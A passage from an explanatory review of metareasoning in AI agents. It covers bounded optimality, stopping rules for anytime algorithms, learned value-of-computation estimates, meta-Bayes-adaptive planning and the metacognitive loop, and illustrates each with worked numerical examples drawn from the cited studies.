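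The first theorem in this work sets an upper limit on how much harder metareasoning is than the base problem, and the second places the two in the same complexity class. Both results are weaker than the claim in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, which cites this work as a proof that optimal metareasoning is harder than optimal reasoning. The argument that metareasoning takes more computation in practice rests on the size of the new problem. With 10,000 states of the world and a planner that runs for a million steps, the agent would have to consider 10 billion pairs.

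Lin and colleagues give three reasons why the optimum is "utterly impractical" despite their theorems:

- Metareasoning costs appreciably more than solving the base problem, so the agent would have to divide its time between metareasoning and planning. That is a new metareasoning problem, with another one above it.
- Their construction runs the planner to the end before it can tell the agent whether to plan. By then the agent has a complete plan and no longer needs the advice. They don't prove that every construction has this flaw, but they can't rule it out without knowing more about the planner.
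- The theorems assume that the agent knows in advance how the planner will move from one configuration to the next. Without this knowledge, it would have to learn the planner's behaviour by trial and error, which takes even more computation.

In the drone example, the agent should run a second round of planning only because that round will find a better route, but it can't know this until it has run the round.

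### Who decides how long to decide?

An agent that thinks about how long to plan should arguably also think about how long to spend on that decision, and so on without end. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) calls this "Hamlet's problem". *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) describes it as a choice between acting and computing that the agent faces again after every computation. The problems also grow at each level. A program would need at least 10 billion steps just to read the metareasoning problem with 10 billion pairs, so the problem of deciding when to stop that program would have at least $10^{20}$ pairs.

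Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, turn the regress into an objection to metareasoning as a theory of limited agents. An agent with unlimited resources picks the policy $\pi$ with the highest value $U(\pi)$. An agent that metareasons subtracts the cost $C(\pi)$ of evaluating the policy and maximises

$$U'(\pi) = U(\pi) - C(\pi)$$

But this is another maximisation problem of the same form, and $U'$ leaves out the computation needed to solve it. Like Russell and Subramanian, Ortega and colleagues think the meta-level problem is typically harder than the original. They conclude that an agent can never fully account for its own limits, but accept that metareasoning can still be useful.

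The claim that the meta-level problem is harder is given without proof, and it has exceptions. Suppose every policy is worth between 0 and 1, and the agent examines policies in a fixed order, losing 0.01 in value for each one. No policy after the first hundred or so can be worth more than the value lost in reaching it, so the agent can ignore the rest, even if there are a million. But the regress remains, because the agent still has to decide how many of the first hundred to examine.

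Ortega and colleagues model the agent as searching until it unexpectedly runs out of resources. In their simplest algorithm, the agent draws candidate policies at random and accepts each with a probability that depends on its value and on a parameter for how demanding the agent is. In a simulation with a million policies, more demanding agents found better policies, but extra search brought diminishing returns. The random order also protects against an adversary, who could otherwise put the good policies at the end of the list. Still, somebody has to set the parameter, which largely determines how long the agent searches.

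*Defeasible Decisions* avoids the regress by accepting a suboptimal decision at the highest level. An agent can make that decision quickly with a fixed rule, but this leaves open which rule it should use.

### Choosing the program in advance

Russell and Subramanian leave that choice to the designer. Their bounded-optimal program for a machine $M$ is

$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} \sum_{E} p(E)\, V(l, M, E)$$

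where $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that the machine can run, $p(E)$ is the probability of facing environment $E$, and $V$ is the value that the program achieves there. $V$ already reflects every delay, including any caused by metareasoning. If metareasoning isn't worth its cost on this machine, the best program does none.

Such a program always exists. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of chess programs, and at least one of them must have the best expected results under tournament rules. Russell and Subramanian don't say which one it is. The designer's search takes time too, but it happens before the agent has to act, and it doesn't have to be perfect for the agent to benefit.

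For simple agents, a designer can find the optimum. Russell and Subramanian's example is a machine that reads the postcodes on letters and must finish each letter before the next arrives. It runs a fixed sequence of recognition procedures and, when time is up, uses the answer from the best one it has completed. The designer works out the best sequence in advance from the procedures' running times, their expected quality and the distribution of arrival times, so the machine doesn't have to decide how long to compute. In a simulation with a letter every ten seconds on average, the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single procedure.

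The designer's solution may stop being optimal if the environment changes. In one of their examples, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and earn 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the first 10 seconds. The table applies their formula to this case and to two others, in which the deadline comes within 5 or within 20 seconds:

| Program | Within 10 seconds | Within 5 seconds | Within 20 seconds |
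|---|---|---|---|
| 5-second procedure only | 0.25 | 0 | 0.375 |
| 2-second, then 5-second | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.375 |
| 2-second, then 5-second, then 7-second | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.435 |
| Best possible | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.455 |

All three programs are optimal for the original deadlines, so bounded optimality gives the designer no reason to prefer one. If deadlines become tighter, the first program earns nothing, while the other two remain optimal. If deadlines become looser, the third program comes close to the optimum, because its last procedure sometimes has time to finish. A designer who anticipates these changes can include them in $p(E)$ and would then choose the third program.

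Russell and Subramanian also show how to build a universal program that works under any time pressure. It runs the best program for a deadline of 1 unit, then the best for 2, then for 4, 8 and so on. Suppose the actual deadline is $t$. The first deadline in the doubling series that is at least $t$ is less than $2t$, and all the runs up to and including that one take less than $4t$ in total. On a machine four times as fast, the universal program therefore has an answer by time $t$ at least as good as that of a program designed for that deadline. This protects the agent when it doesn't know how much time it has, but requires much faster hardware. If delay makes an answer less valuable but there is no deadline, the program also needs a quality threshold at which to stop.

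Errors in the designer's estimates do limited harm. If each learned procedure is within $\epsilon$ of the best one with the same running time, and each estimate of quality is within $\epsilon_q$ of the truth, the resulting program is within $\epsilon + 2\epsilon_q$ of the optimum. With $\epsilon = 0.02$ and $\epsilon_q = 0.01$, the loss is at most 0.04. This bound is guaranteed only if the letters the machine sorts come from the same distribution as the letters it learned from. If people start to write their postcodes differently, the estimates may be wrong by any amount.

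Russell and Subramanian recognise that this assumption is too restrictive. They expect some learning agents to have no stable optimal program and to have to rewrite themselves as they become obsolete. Such an agent must decide when to rewrite itself and how long to spend on it, so it faces at run time the problem that the designer had solved in advance. Bounded optimality therefore resolves the regress for environments that the designer can describe, but gives little help with unforeseen changes.

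One way to prepare for unfamiliar situations is to give the controller a signal that it is in one. Labiosa and Hanna (2026), in *When to Plan*, train a controller to choose between a slow planner and a fast policy made of several neural networks, which were trained on only some of the situations the agent will meet. The controller receives the networks' uncertainty (measured in some tasks by how much they disagree), the distance to the goal, its own last choice, and the recent history of these values. It doesn't receive the situation itself, because it might then fail in unfamiliar situations just as the fast policy does.

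In simulated navigation tasks, this controller reached the goal in less time than an agent that always planned or one that never did. It also relied more on the fast policy as that policy improved. However, Labiosa and Hanna assume that the planner finds good actions everywhere. If the world changes so that the planner's model is wrong, the agent will still use the planner when the fast policy is uncertain, even though the planner is no longer reliable. The networks could also agree on a wrong action, and the controller would not detect the error.

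### Estimating the value of thinking from shrinking bounds

Lin and colleagues' own controller needs no training. It relies on an anytime planner called Bounded Real-Time Dynamic Programming (Bounded RTDP), which simulates journeys to the goal. For each action in each state, the planner keeps a lower and an upper bound on the cost of reaching the goal, and these bounds move closer together as it runs. When the agent pauses the planner, it recommends the action with the lowest upper bound. If the initial bounds meet a consistency condition, the plan's expected cost never exceeds its upper bound.

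The controller estimates the value of computation as the expected cost of following the current plan minus the expected cost of thinking first. It uses the myopic rule to keep this estimate manageable, but it repeats the estimate at every step, so the agent can keep thinking as long as the value stays positive.

The controller still has to predict how the next round of planning will change the bounds. It assumes that each upper bound will fall by no more than it fell in the last round, with every smaller amount equally likely. In the better of two versions, it also assumes that the bounds for all actions will fall by the same fraction of their previous drops. If one falls by half as much as last time, so do the others.

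Suppose action A has an upper bound of 20, which fell by 2 in the last round, and action B has an upper bound of 22, which fell by 8. Let $\rho$ be the next fall as a fraction of the last one. The bounds after the next round will be

$$A: 20 - 2\rho \qquad B: 22 - 8\rho$$

B becomes the better choice when $\rho$ is above 1/3, which has a probability of 2/3. If the agent thinks and then picks the better action, its expected cost is 17.67. If it commits to A now, the expected bound for A is 19. The value of thinking is the difference, 1.33, so another round of thinking is worthwhile if it costs less than that and doesn't move the agent somewhere worse.

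The controller uses A's predicted bound of 19 instead of its current bound of 20. With the current bound, it would count the drop in A's estimate as a benefit of the next round even if the agent took A anyway. Using the predicted bound for both choices makes the value of thinking zero whenever thinking can't change the plan.

The other version treats the falls as independent. In the example, it puts the value of thinking at 1.58 instead of 1.33 because it includes cases where B's bound falls a lot and A's barely changes. Such cases are unlikely if the same simulated journeys determine both bounds, and Lin and colleagues expect this version to overestimate the value of thinking.

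To save time, the controller compares only the two most promising actions in each state that the agent might drift into. With $K$ such states and $|A|$ actions, the estimate takes time proportional to $K|A|$, whereas comparing all the actions would take time proportional to $K|A|^2$. The controller avoids the regress by not calculating whether the estimate is worth making.

### Tests on a windy grid

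Lin and colleagues tested the controller on a grid of 100 by 100 cells with the goal in the top right corner. In the first world, the agent starts in the bottom right corner and moves 11 cells at a time, while the wind pushes it 10. The wind usually blows south in the column that contains the start and the goal, and north everywhere else. The default plan is based on an underestimate of how hard the direct route is. Its cost of 1,089 equals 99 moves at 11 each, one for each row the agent must climb. The best plan costs about a tenth as much.

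They ran two sets of experiments in this world, one varying the cost of thinking and the other the cost of acting. In a second world, called Traps, thinking and acting each cost 100 in the starting cell, but elsewhere thinking costs 10 and acting costs 11. In two other worlds, the wind also carries the agent while it thinks.

To measure how much metareasoning could help, Lin and colleagues would have liked to divide the cost of the default plan by the cost of optimal metareasoning. Since they couldn't compute the latter, they used the cost of the best plan with no charge for finding it. This gives an upper bound on the possible improvement:

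| World | Default plan | Best plan | Upper bound on improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind, varying cost of thinking | 1,089 | 103.9 | 10.5 times |
| Wind, varying cost of acting | 767.3 | 68.1 | 11.3 times |
| Traps | 979 | 113.5 | 8.6 times |
| Drift while thinking | 251.4 | 66 | 3.8 times |
| Drift while thinking, with an extra helpful wind | 119.4 | 66 | 1.8 times |

Each method ran 1,000 times in each condition. One comparison method planned only at the start, for a fixed number of rounds. Another planned at each step with a fixed probability. A third planned only when the controller would have lacked the information to make an estimate.

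In the first world, the controller beat even the best version of each rival at every cost of thinking and acting. The rivals' best settings varied with those costs, and the agent could not have known them in advance. The controller also beat the rival that made no estimates, so its gains came at least partly from predicting how the bounds would change. In Traps, it thought once in the high-cost starting cell, then moved to a lower-cost cell and did the rest of its thinking there. The version of the controller with independent falls also improved on the default plan, but by less.

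These results show that a controller that needs little computation can help an agent recover from a very poor starting plan. They provide no evidence about an agent with a wrong model of its world, because the agent always had the correct probabilities for the wind. The experiments also penalized the agent only for moving and thinking, not for the controller's own calculations.

The controller did much worse in the first world where the agent drifts while it thinks. The wind there blows west, away from the goal, almost everywhere, and helps only in the bottom row and the rightmost column. The rival that planned for one to three rounds at the start was close to optimal, because it drifted only a little and then left with a slightly better plan.

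The controller did well in many runs there, but it sometimes got stuck. It estimates the value of thinking from how far the bounds fell in the last round. In a cell that the planner has never examined, it has no such record, so it thinks for another round by default. Meanwhile, the wind carries the agent to another unfamiliar cell, where the same rule applies. The rule normally adds one extra round of planning, but in these runs it could keep the agent thinking as it drifted across the grid, which raised the average cost.

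In the last world, the top row has a wind that blows east towards the goal. This lowers the upper bound on improvement from 3.8 to 1.8, but the controller did much better, because an agent that had drifted west could still use the top row to recover. The room for improvement at the start was therefore a poor guide to how well metareasoning would work, and it mattered less here than how easily the agent could undo a bad decision to think.

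Lin and colleagues also tried a controller that looked several rounds ahead, which might anticipate such trouble and recognise when a first round of planning is useless without a second, as in the drone example. It performed poorly because each prediction relied on earlier ones and the errors accumulated. For instance, if a controller overestimates by 20% how much each round will achieve relative to the one before, its estimate for the fifth round is about 2.5 times too high. They report this result in one sentence, without figures, so it's unclear how far ahead the controller could have looked before the errors outweighed the benefit. The myopic controller makes smaller errors and can correct them at the next step with new information from the planner.

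Lin and colleagues suggest letting the agent plan while it acts. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) does this in versions of Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake that continue while the agent plans. A small neural network, called the gate, sets the length of each search, from one to four frames of the game. During the search, a fast policy chooses the agent's moves. The planner includes those moves in its search, so it plans from the position the agent is likely to be in when the search ends. The gate learns from the results of whole games, including games in which a long search made the agent act too late.

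Running the gate takes far less time than a search, so deciding how long to think adds negligible time. In these three games, and in timed versions of Hex and Go, the gate outperformed every fixed amount of search. It also worked without retraining when the game and the agent ran on separate processors in real time. Unlike Labiosa and Hanna's controller, this gate takes the raw game state as input, so it could choose the wrong amount of search in positions unlike those it trained on.

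## Deciding when to stop an algorithm that can always be interrupted

The planning agents in the previous examples had to account for the world changing while they planned. The controller's task is much easier if the only effect of delay is a known loss of utility. If the agent is also running a single anytime algorithm on a single problem, the controller only has to decide when to stop it.

Suppose the algorithm's answers are worth 50, 70, 80 and 85 after one, two, three and four steps. The table shows what is left after paying for the steps:

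| Steps | Worth of the answer | Net value at 8 per step | Net value at 16 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 42 | 34 |
| 2 | 70 | 54 | 38 |
| 3 | 80 | 56 | 32 |
| 4 | 85 | 53 | 21 |

If each step reduces the agent's payoff by 8, the agent should stop after three steps. If the reduction doubles to 16, it should stop after two, and a controller with the stored rule "stop after three steps" earns 32 instead of 38.

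The myopic rule gets both cases right. It continues as long as the next step adds more than the time penalty for taking it, and the gains here are 20, 10 and 5. But suppose the answers are worth 50, 52 and 80 after one, two and three steps, with the original penalty of 8 per step. The second step adds only 2, so the myopic rule stops after the first with a net value of 42, although three steps would have given 56.

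Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, prove that the myopic rule is optimal under two conditions. Evaluating the rule must take negligible time, and once another step is not worth the delay, no later step can be worth its delay either. The second condition holds if the expected gain from a step never rises as the answer improves and the loss from delaying by one step never falls as time passes. They think many applications meet these conditions. One exception they mention is an algorithm for calculating probabilities in networks like the ventilator program's. Its answers may barely improve at first and then improve substantially.

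### Working out a stopping policy in advance

In practice, an algorithm makes faster progress on some problems than on others. Suppose its answer is always worth 50 after one step. Half of all runs are slow and reach 60 after two steps and 62 after three. The other half are fast and reach 70 and then 90. With steps at 8 each, the net values are:

| Type of run | Stop after 1 step | Stop after 2 steps | Stop after 3 steps |
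|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 42 | 44 | 38 |
| Fast | 42 | 54 | 66 |
| Average | 42 | 49 | 52 |

A controller that fixes the running time beforehand should choose three steps, which gives an average of 52. Checking the answer after two steps raises the average to 55, because the controller can stop the slow runs with 44 and let the fast ones continue to 66.

Hansen and Zilberstein's method finds the best policy of this kind. The designer first runs the algorithm on many sample problems to estimate $\Pr(q_j \mid q_i, \Delta t)$, the probability that an answer of quality $q_i$ will have quality $q_j$ after a further time $\Delta t$. The designer also specifies $U(q,t)$, the worth of an answer of quality $q$ at time $t$. Dynamic programming then works backwards from the last time step and calculates the value of each combination of quality and time:

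$$V(q_i,t) = \max\Big\{\,U(q_i,t),\ \sum_j \Pr(q_j \mid q_i,\Delta t)\,V(q_j,\,t+\Delta t)\Big\}$$

The first term is the value of stopping and the second is the value of continuing for one step and then following the best policy. In the example, a slow run after two steps is worth the larger of 44 and 38, and a fast run is worth the larger of 54 and 66. After one step, stopping is worth 42 and continuing is worth the average of 44 and 66, which is 55.

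With $m$ levels of quality and $n$ time steps, the calculation takes time proportional to $m^2n$. For 100 levels and 100 steps, that is about a million operations, which the designer runs before the agent has to act. At run time, the controller only looks up the answer's current quality and the time in a table. The stopping decision requires little computation, even though it accounts for all later decisions, because one number, the quality of the answer, represents the algorithm's entire internal state.

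This simplification is also the method's main assumption. The policy is optimal if further progress can be predicted from current quality alone, and whether that's true depends on how the designer measures quality. Hansen and Zilberstein's example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities. If the shortest tour has length 100 in one case and 250 in another, a tour of length 260 leaves a lot of room for improvement in the first case and hardly any in the second. The ratio to the shortest length would be a better measure, but the shortest length is unknown while the algorithm is running, so the controller has to use an estimate or a bound.

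Looking at the answer may also take time. If each check costs $C$, the policy has to specify how long to run the algorithm next and whether to check the answer at the end of that time or simply stop. Hansen and Zilberstein extend the formula to cover this:

$$V_c(q_i,t) = \max_{\Delta t}\ \max\Big\{\sum_j \Pr(q_j \mid q_i,\Delta t)\,U(q_j,t+\Delta t),\ \sum_j \Pr(q_j \mid q_i,\Delta t)\,V_c(q_j,t+\Delta t) - C\Big\}$$

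In the example, checking after two steps raises the average from 52 to 55. If the check carries a penalty of 2, the controller should make it, for a net average of 53. If the penalty is 5, the controller should run all three steps without checking.

The optimality proofs assume that the profile is correct, and the effect of an error depends on which part of the profile is wrong. Suppose the problems change so that only one run in ten is fast. The fixed plan of three steps now earns 40.8 on average, less than stopping after one step would earn. If checks are free, the policy that checks after two steps earns 46.2 and is still the best policy, even though the profile's stored probability is badly wrong, because the check shows which type of run is under way. Now suppose instead that slow runs jump from 60 to 90 in the third step. The stored policy still stops them after two steps and earns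 44, when a third step would earn 66, because an answer worth 60 no longer means that progress is nearly over.

The method takes little computation partly because a single agent decides when to stop. *Bounded Rationality in Multiagent Systems Using Decentralized Metareasoning* (Zilberstein and Carlin) considers agents that each work on one part of a larger problem, such as two rovers planning which rocks to sample. When any agent stops, they all stop. Finding the best joint policy is NP-hard even if every agent can check its own progress without overhead, because no agent can see the others' progress.

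### Predicting progress from the current run

*Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction* (Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein, 2018) gives two reasons to do without a profile. Building one often means solving more than a thousand sample problems to the end, which can take days or weeks if they are complex. The designer also has to rebuild it whenever the algorithm, the type of problem or the computer changes.

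Their controller uses only what it observes in the current run. About every tenth of a second, it records the quality of the answer and fits a curve to all the records so far:

$$f(x) = \theta_1\, g(x+\theta_2) + \theta_3$$

Here $x$ is time and $g$ is a function that eventually levels off or slows down, such as the arctangent or the logarithm. The controller fits $\theta_1$, $\theta_2$ and $\theta_3$ to the records, then extends the curve into the future. A myopic version stops if the next point on the curve is worth no more than the current answer after subtracting the cost of time, while a nonmyopic version stops only if no later point is worth more.

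Svegliato and colleagues compared both versions with Hansen and Zilberstein's methods, usually on 50 problems of each type. On travelling salesman problems with 50 to 90 cities, the nonmyopic version lost 1.1–1.6% in value by stopping at the wrong time, compared with 1.8–3.7% for dynamic programming with a stored profile. The myopic rules lost 14–37% with curve fitting and 34–57% with a profile. Looking further ahead mattered much more on these problems than the source of the predictions.

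They also tested the controllers on scheduling jobs, on assigning facilities to locations, and on a simulated robot planning a path with a low risk of collision. These are the average net values for the nonmyopic controllers:

| Task | Curve fitted to current run | Stored profile |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling, size 20 | 119.2 | 115.6 |
| Scheduling, size 40 | 102.6 | 95.6 |
| Assignment, size 100 | 165.6 | 162.8 |
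| Assignment, size 200 | 164.8 | 162.8 |
| Robot in an office | 88.4 | 79.1 |
| Robot in a mine, map S | 87.9 | 56.0 |
| Robot in a mine, map L | 86.7 | 70.8 |

On the robot tasks, even the myopic version of curve fitting beat dynamic programming with a profile. The path planner's improvements shrink steadily, so a myopic rule overlooks little later improvement. The profile averages over starting positions, even though progress varies a lot between them. Svegliato and colleagues also ran their nonmyopic controller on a physical robot. When delay was penalized heavily, the robot took a risky path between boxes. When delay was penalized lightly, it planned for longer and avoided the boxes entirely.

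The method that lost every comparison has a proof of optimality, but Svegliato and colleagues explain that the proof requires an exact profile, and real profiles are inexact for several reasons. A profile describes the average problem, rounds quality and time to a few levels, and reflects the processor and memory conditions under which the designer built it. The sample problems may also differ from the ones the agent later meets. These explanations are plausible, but the experiments don't measure their effects separately. Svegliato and colleagues report no test in which they built a profile on one type of problem and used it on another, so the results don't show how much of the advantage comes from coping with change.

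Curve fitting has a clear advantage when problems change between runs, because the controller has no old profile to mislead it. But it still assumes that progress follows a certain shape. In the earlier example with answers worth 50, 52 and 80, a logarithmic curve through the first two points predicts a gain of less than 2 in the third step, so the controller would stop. An S-shaped arctangent curve could represent the late jump, but two points are too few to tell whether the curve is about to rise or has already levelled off. On the travelling salesman problems, the prediction error started at up to 21% and fell below 7% as the records accumulated, so the controller's earliest decisions to continue or stop are based on its least accurate predictions.

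A single predicted curve also leaves out the value of being able to stop later. With the same slow and fast runs but a deduction of 16 per step, stopping after one step gives a net value of 34. The average run would have a net value of 33 after two steps and 28 after three, so a controller with a perfect forecast of the average stops after one. A controller that uses dynamic programming continues, because it can stop the slow runs after two steps with 28 and let the fast ones reach 42, for an average of 35.

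If only the cost of time changes, neither approach needs new data. The curve-fitting controller can use the new cost immediately. A stored profile remains valid, so the designer only has to repeat the short backward calculation to update the policy.

### Learning what a computation is worth

Stopping is harder when the agent also has to choose among several computations. *Learning to select computations* gives the example of an official who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives. She can run a limited number of weather simulations, each covering one city. The penalty is 1 for evacuating a city and 20 for failing to evacuate one that suffers heavy damage, so she should evacuate a city if its probability of heavy damage is above 5%.

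Her initial estimate for each city is 10%, so without simulations she evacuates. If one simulation shows no serious damage, the estimate falls to 5%, and the two choices are equally good. If a second simulation also shows none, the estimate falls to 3.3%, and leaving people where they are has an expected cost of 0.67, compared with 1 for evacuating. The first simulation therefore has no value on its own, and if she followed a myopic rule she would never run it.

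An upper limit on the first simulation's value is easier to find than the value itself. Learning the city's exact risk would reduce her expected cost by about 0.66, and no sequence of simulations of that city can reduce it by more. So the value of the first simulation, if she follows it with the best later ones, is between 0 and 0.66, before deducting anything for the computation itself.

The method in *Learning to select computations* estimates where between such limits the true value lies. It is called Bayesian metalevel policy search, and it approximates the value of a computation $c$ given beliefs $b$ by a weighted sum:

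$$\widehat{\text{VOC}}(c,b) = w_1\,\text{VOI}_1(c,b) + w_2\,\text{VPI}(b) + w_3\,\text{VPI}_{\text{sub}}(c,b) - w_4\,\text{cost}(c)$$

$\text{VOI}_1$ is the myopic gain before costs, $\text{VPI}$ is the gain from knowing everything, and $\text{VPI}_{\text{sub}}$ is the gain from knowing everything relevant to this computation, such as the risk to one city. The first three weights sum to 1. The last weight is at least 1, because one computation may lead to others that also have costs. The agent performs the computation with the highest estimate and stops when no estimate is positive.

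Training consists of trying a set of weights in many simulated decisions, measuring the average result, and using that result to choose the next set. With so few weights, this search needs little data. In tests with two to five options, the search usually found a nearly optimal policy within ten rounds.

In a test of stopping decisions alone, the agent could gather up to 29 pieces of evidence before predicting which of two outcomes would occur. The learned policy was at most 5.2% below the optimum and on average 20% better than the myopic rule. When the agent had to choose among two to five options, the learned policy scored 0.654, compared with 0.660 for the optimum and 0.60 for the myopic rule. A general-purpose neural network scored 0.58 after more than five times as much training. In planning problems with up to six moves, the learned policy earned 0.392 per move, compared with 0.307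 for the myopic rule.

The best weights depend on the penalty for each computation, so weights learned at one penalty may be wrong at another. In the stopping test, when the penalty was 0.001, the formula that best matched the true values had a weight of 0.76 on perfect information and 0.46 on the myopic gain (the weights didn't have to add up to 1 in this analysis). When the penalty was 0.1, all the weight was on the myopic gain, presumably because an agent facing such a large penalty will rarely perform a second computation.

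The tornado example includes a limited test of transfer. The researchers trained the weights for 20 cities and 50 simulations, then used them for 10 and 30 cities, with simulations that took between 15 minutes and 16 hours of a 24-hour total. The learned policy led to better evacuation decisions than spreading the simulations evenly over the cities. Choosing a simulation took a few milliseconds. Even if each choice had taken 3.6 seconds, the controller would have used the time for at most one simulation.

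This test varied the size of the problem and the time for each computation, but kept the penalties for errors and the initial risk estimates the same. The method also assumes that the agent has an exact model of how its computations change its beliefs. If the simulations systematically underestimated the damage, the decision-maker could become confident that a city was safe and stop too early, and the formula would not detect the error. The tornado test compared the method only with the even spread, so it doesn't show how the myopic rule would have performed.

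### Stopping a planner when the quality of its plan is uncertain

All of these controllers need a measure of how good the current answer is. A planner that handles uncertain outcomes may not have one, because finding the expected cost of a plan can mean simulating it many times. Budd, Lacerda and Hawes (2024), in *Stop! Planner Time*, train a controller that doesn't need this measure when it makes decisions.

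They use an adjustable version of Bounded RTDP, the planner in Lin and colleagues' experiments. The controller receives a few features of the planner's internal state and some facts about the problem, including the penalty for thinking. At each step it either carries out the current plan or continues planning with one of four settings, which range from slow and accurate to fast and rough.

The controller learns by trial and error on randomly generated problems. Each thinking step during training carries a penalty, and when the controller stops, the program simulates the finished plan repeatedly to estimate its expected cost. These evaluations take place during training, when time is plentiful, and from them the controller learns which features and facts tend to go with good plans.

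In one set of problems, the agent collects treasure from a sea floor, where deeper treasure tends to be more valuable. The plan improves a little when the planner finds a shorter route to the same treasure and a lot when it finds a better treasure, so progress doesn't slow steadily. In the other set, the agent drives a car around a race track. In both, the agent's attempts to accelerate fail with a probability between 0 and 0.3, and each of up to 20 thinking steps carries a penalty of between 0 and 10.

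Budd and colleagues compared the learned controller with two simpler ways of judging the plan:

- One took the midpoint between the planner's lower and upper bounds on the plan's cost. The bounds are very loose at first, and on the treasure problems this made the controller stop too soon.
- The other simulated the current plan at every step. This was accurate, but it raised the cost of thinking by roughly 50–100%, so the controller learned to stop very early.

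They trained eight copies of each controller and tested them on 1,000 new problems of each type. The full controller had significantly lower total costs than both alternatives. It also did better than versions that weren't given the facts about the problem or couldn't change the planner's settings. But on the race track, a version that received no features of the planner's state did about as well on average, with more varied results, so the controller seems to have gained little there from monitoring the planner.

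On the treasure problems, the controller stopped sooner when the penalty for computation time was high, and it chose settings that gave rough plans quickly. Doubling that penalty from 4 to 8 would stay within the range it trained on. But the test problems came from the same generator as the training problems, and Budd and colleagues didn't train a controller on one type of problem and test it on the other, so the tests don't show what the controller would do if, for example, accelerating failed 60% of the time.

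### Metareasoning when the rewards are unknown

An agent in an unfamiliar environment can learn by acting as well as by thinking. In *Metareasoning in uncertain environments*, Godara, Aléman and Yu (2024) extend the metalevel decision process to an agent that doesn't know the rewards or the effects of its actions. They call the result a meta Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, or meta-BAMDP.

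Each state in this process has three parts: the state of the world, the agent's beliefs about the unknown rewards and probabilities, and a record of how far it has planned. A physical action can change the first two, while a computation changes only the third and incurs a penalty. The agent doesn't know how the environment will respond, but it knows how it would revise its beliefs after each possible response, so it can plan how to learn.

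Godara and colleagues apply this to a bandit task, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines that each pay 1 with a fixed but unknown probability. Suppose machine A has paid out in two of three tries and the agent has never tried machine B. If it starts by treating all payout probabilities as equally likely, its estimates are now 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B. If the agent stops planning with ten rounds left, it chooses A and expects a total payout of 6.

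The agent can use one computation to consider what would happen if it tried B. If B pays, its estimate rises to 2/3, and the agent can stay with B for the other nine rounds and expect 7 in total. If B doesn't pay, the agent can return to A and expect 5.4. The average is 6.2, compared with 6 for always choosing A, so the computation changes the agent's choice and is worth 0.2 before accounting for the resources it uses. With only two rounds left, trying B is worth 1.13 and A is worth 1.2, so the same computation would leave the choice unchanged and those resources would be wasted.

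The number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of rounds and machines, so Godara and colleagues prove two theorems that let them skip most of those states. An optimal agent computes only when the result can change its next action, and further computation never lowers its estimate of what it can earn. Together, the theorems imply that the agent should stop thinking if the best action already looks at least as good as every alternative would after complete planning.

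Even then the problem is too large to solve exactly, so Godara and colleagues limit how far the agent can plan. The solutions were the same whether they allowed one computation at a time or several, which suggests that a nearly myopic rule is good enough for this task. As the penalty for computation increased, the agents earned less, explored uncertain options less and repeated their choices more. Experiments have found similar changes in people under time pressure or when their memory is heavily loaded, although Godara and colleagues compare only the general patterns in the agents' and people's behavior.

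Unlike the stopping rules above, the meta-BAMDP allows an agent to start without knowing its environment. In the solved cases, though, the payout probabilities stay fixed during the task, and an agent that assumes they are fixed adapts slowly if they change. Suppose a machine has paid out in 40 of 50 tries, and its true probability then drops to 0.2. The agent's estimate starts at 0.79 and takes about 50 more tries to fall to 0.5, because the agent gives old results as much weight as new ones.

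## A learning agent that notices when its world has changed

The slot-machine player would adapt to the drop in payouts much faster if it checked its results for surprises. Suppose it throws out its estimate whenever the machine fails to pay three times in a row. Once the payout probability falls to 0.2, the player takes about 5 tries on average to throw out its old estimate. While the probability is still 0.8, the rule raises a false alarm about once every 155 tries.

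Michael Anderson, Don Perlis and their colleagues made checks of this kind the basis of a general method, the metacognitive loop. The system notes an anomaly, which is a difference between what it expected and what happened. It assesses how serious the anomaly is and what may have caused it, then puts a response in place and monitors whether the response works.

Anderson and Perlis, in *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement*, give two examples of machines that needed such a loop. A driverless vehicle in a race run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, kept trying to drive through a fence that it couldn't detect. A satellite's operators commanded it to turn away from Earth but left out the command to turn back, and once it had turned, it could no longer receive a new one. The vehicle could have noticed its problem if it had expected to move forward, and the satellite if it had expected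 to hear from Earth regularly. Neither would have needed to diagnose the exact problem to stop or try something else.

### Why the loop needs little computation

The system monitors its own performance instead of the whole world, which is too large to model completely. Nobody knows in advance which changes in the world will matter, but the system is small by comparison, and its designer knows which measures of performance to track. *The metacognitive loop I* argues that any change that harms performance will show up in these measures, and that the system can ignore changes that don't affect its performance. A vehicle that tracks its own speed could detect trouble from a fence, deep mud or a flat tyre without a separate detector for each. It may still have to examine its surroundings after something goes wrong, but it will then be looking for the cause of a specific problem.

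The other reason is that a few general responses may be enough for most problems, so the designer doesn't have to prepare a separate repair for every possible fault. *The Metacognitive Loop*, by Haidarian, Dinalankara and colleagues, lists giving up, asking for help, trying again, ignoring the problem, making small random changes, confirming data, checking equipment, shutting down and starting to train. How well these responses work depends on the situation. The satellite couldn't have asked for help because its antenna was pointing the wrong way, but small random turns might have restored contact.

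The researchers also added the loop to a program that takes typed orders for moving trains. Suppose a user asks it to send the Boston train to New York, and the program picks one of several trains in Boston. The user says no and repeats the order. The original program would send the same train again, but the program with the loop detects the contradiction, infers that it may have picked the wrong train, and sends another. If Boston has no other train, it asks for the train's name. When a user doesn't answer a question, a later version repeats the question, then asks whether everything is all right, and finally stops expecting an answer.

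Contradictions are dangerous for a program that reasons by classical logic, because every statement follows from a contradiction. Anderson and Perlis use a system called active logic, which draws inferences one step at a time and keeps track of the current time. If the program believes both a statement and its negation, it can record the conflict at the next step and stop relying on either belief until it resolves the conflict. It handles failed expectations the same way. If it expects to see someone at noon and she isn't there, the expectation contradicts what it observes.

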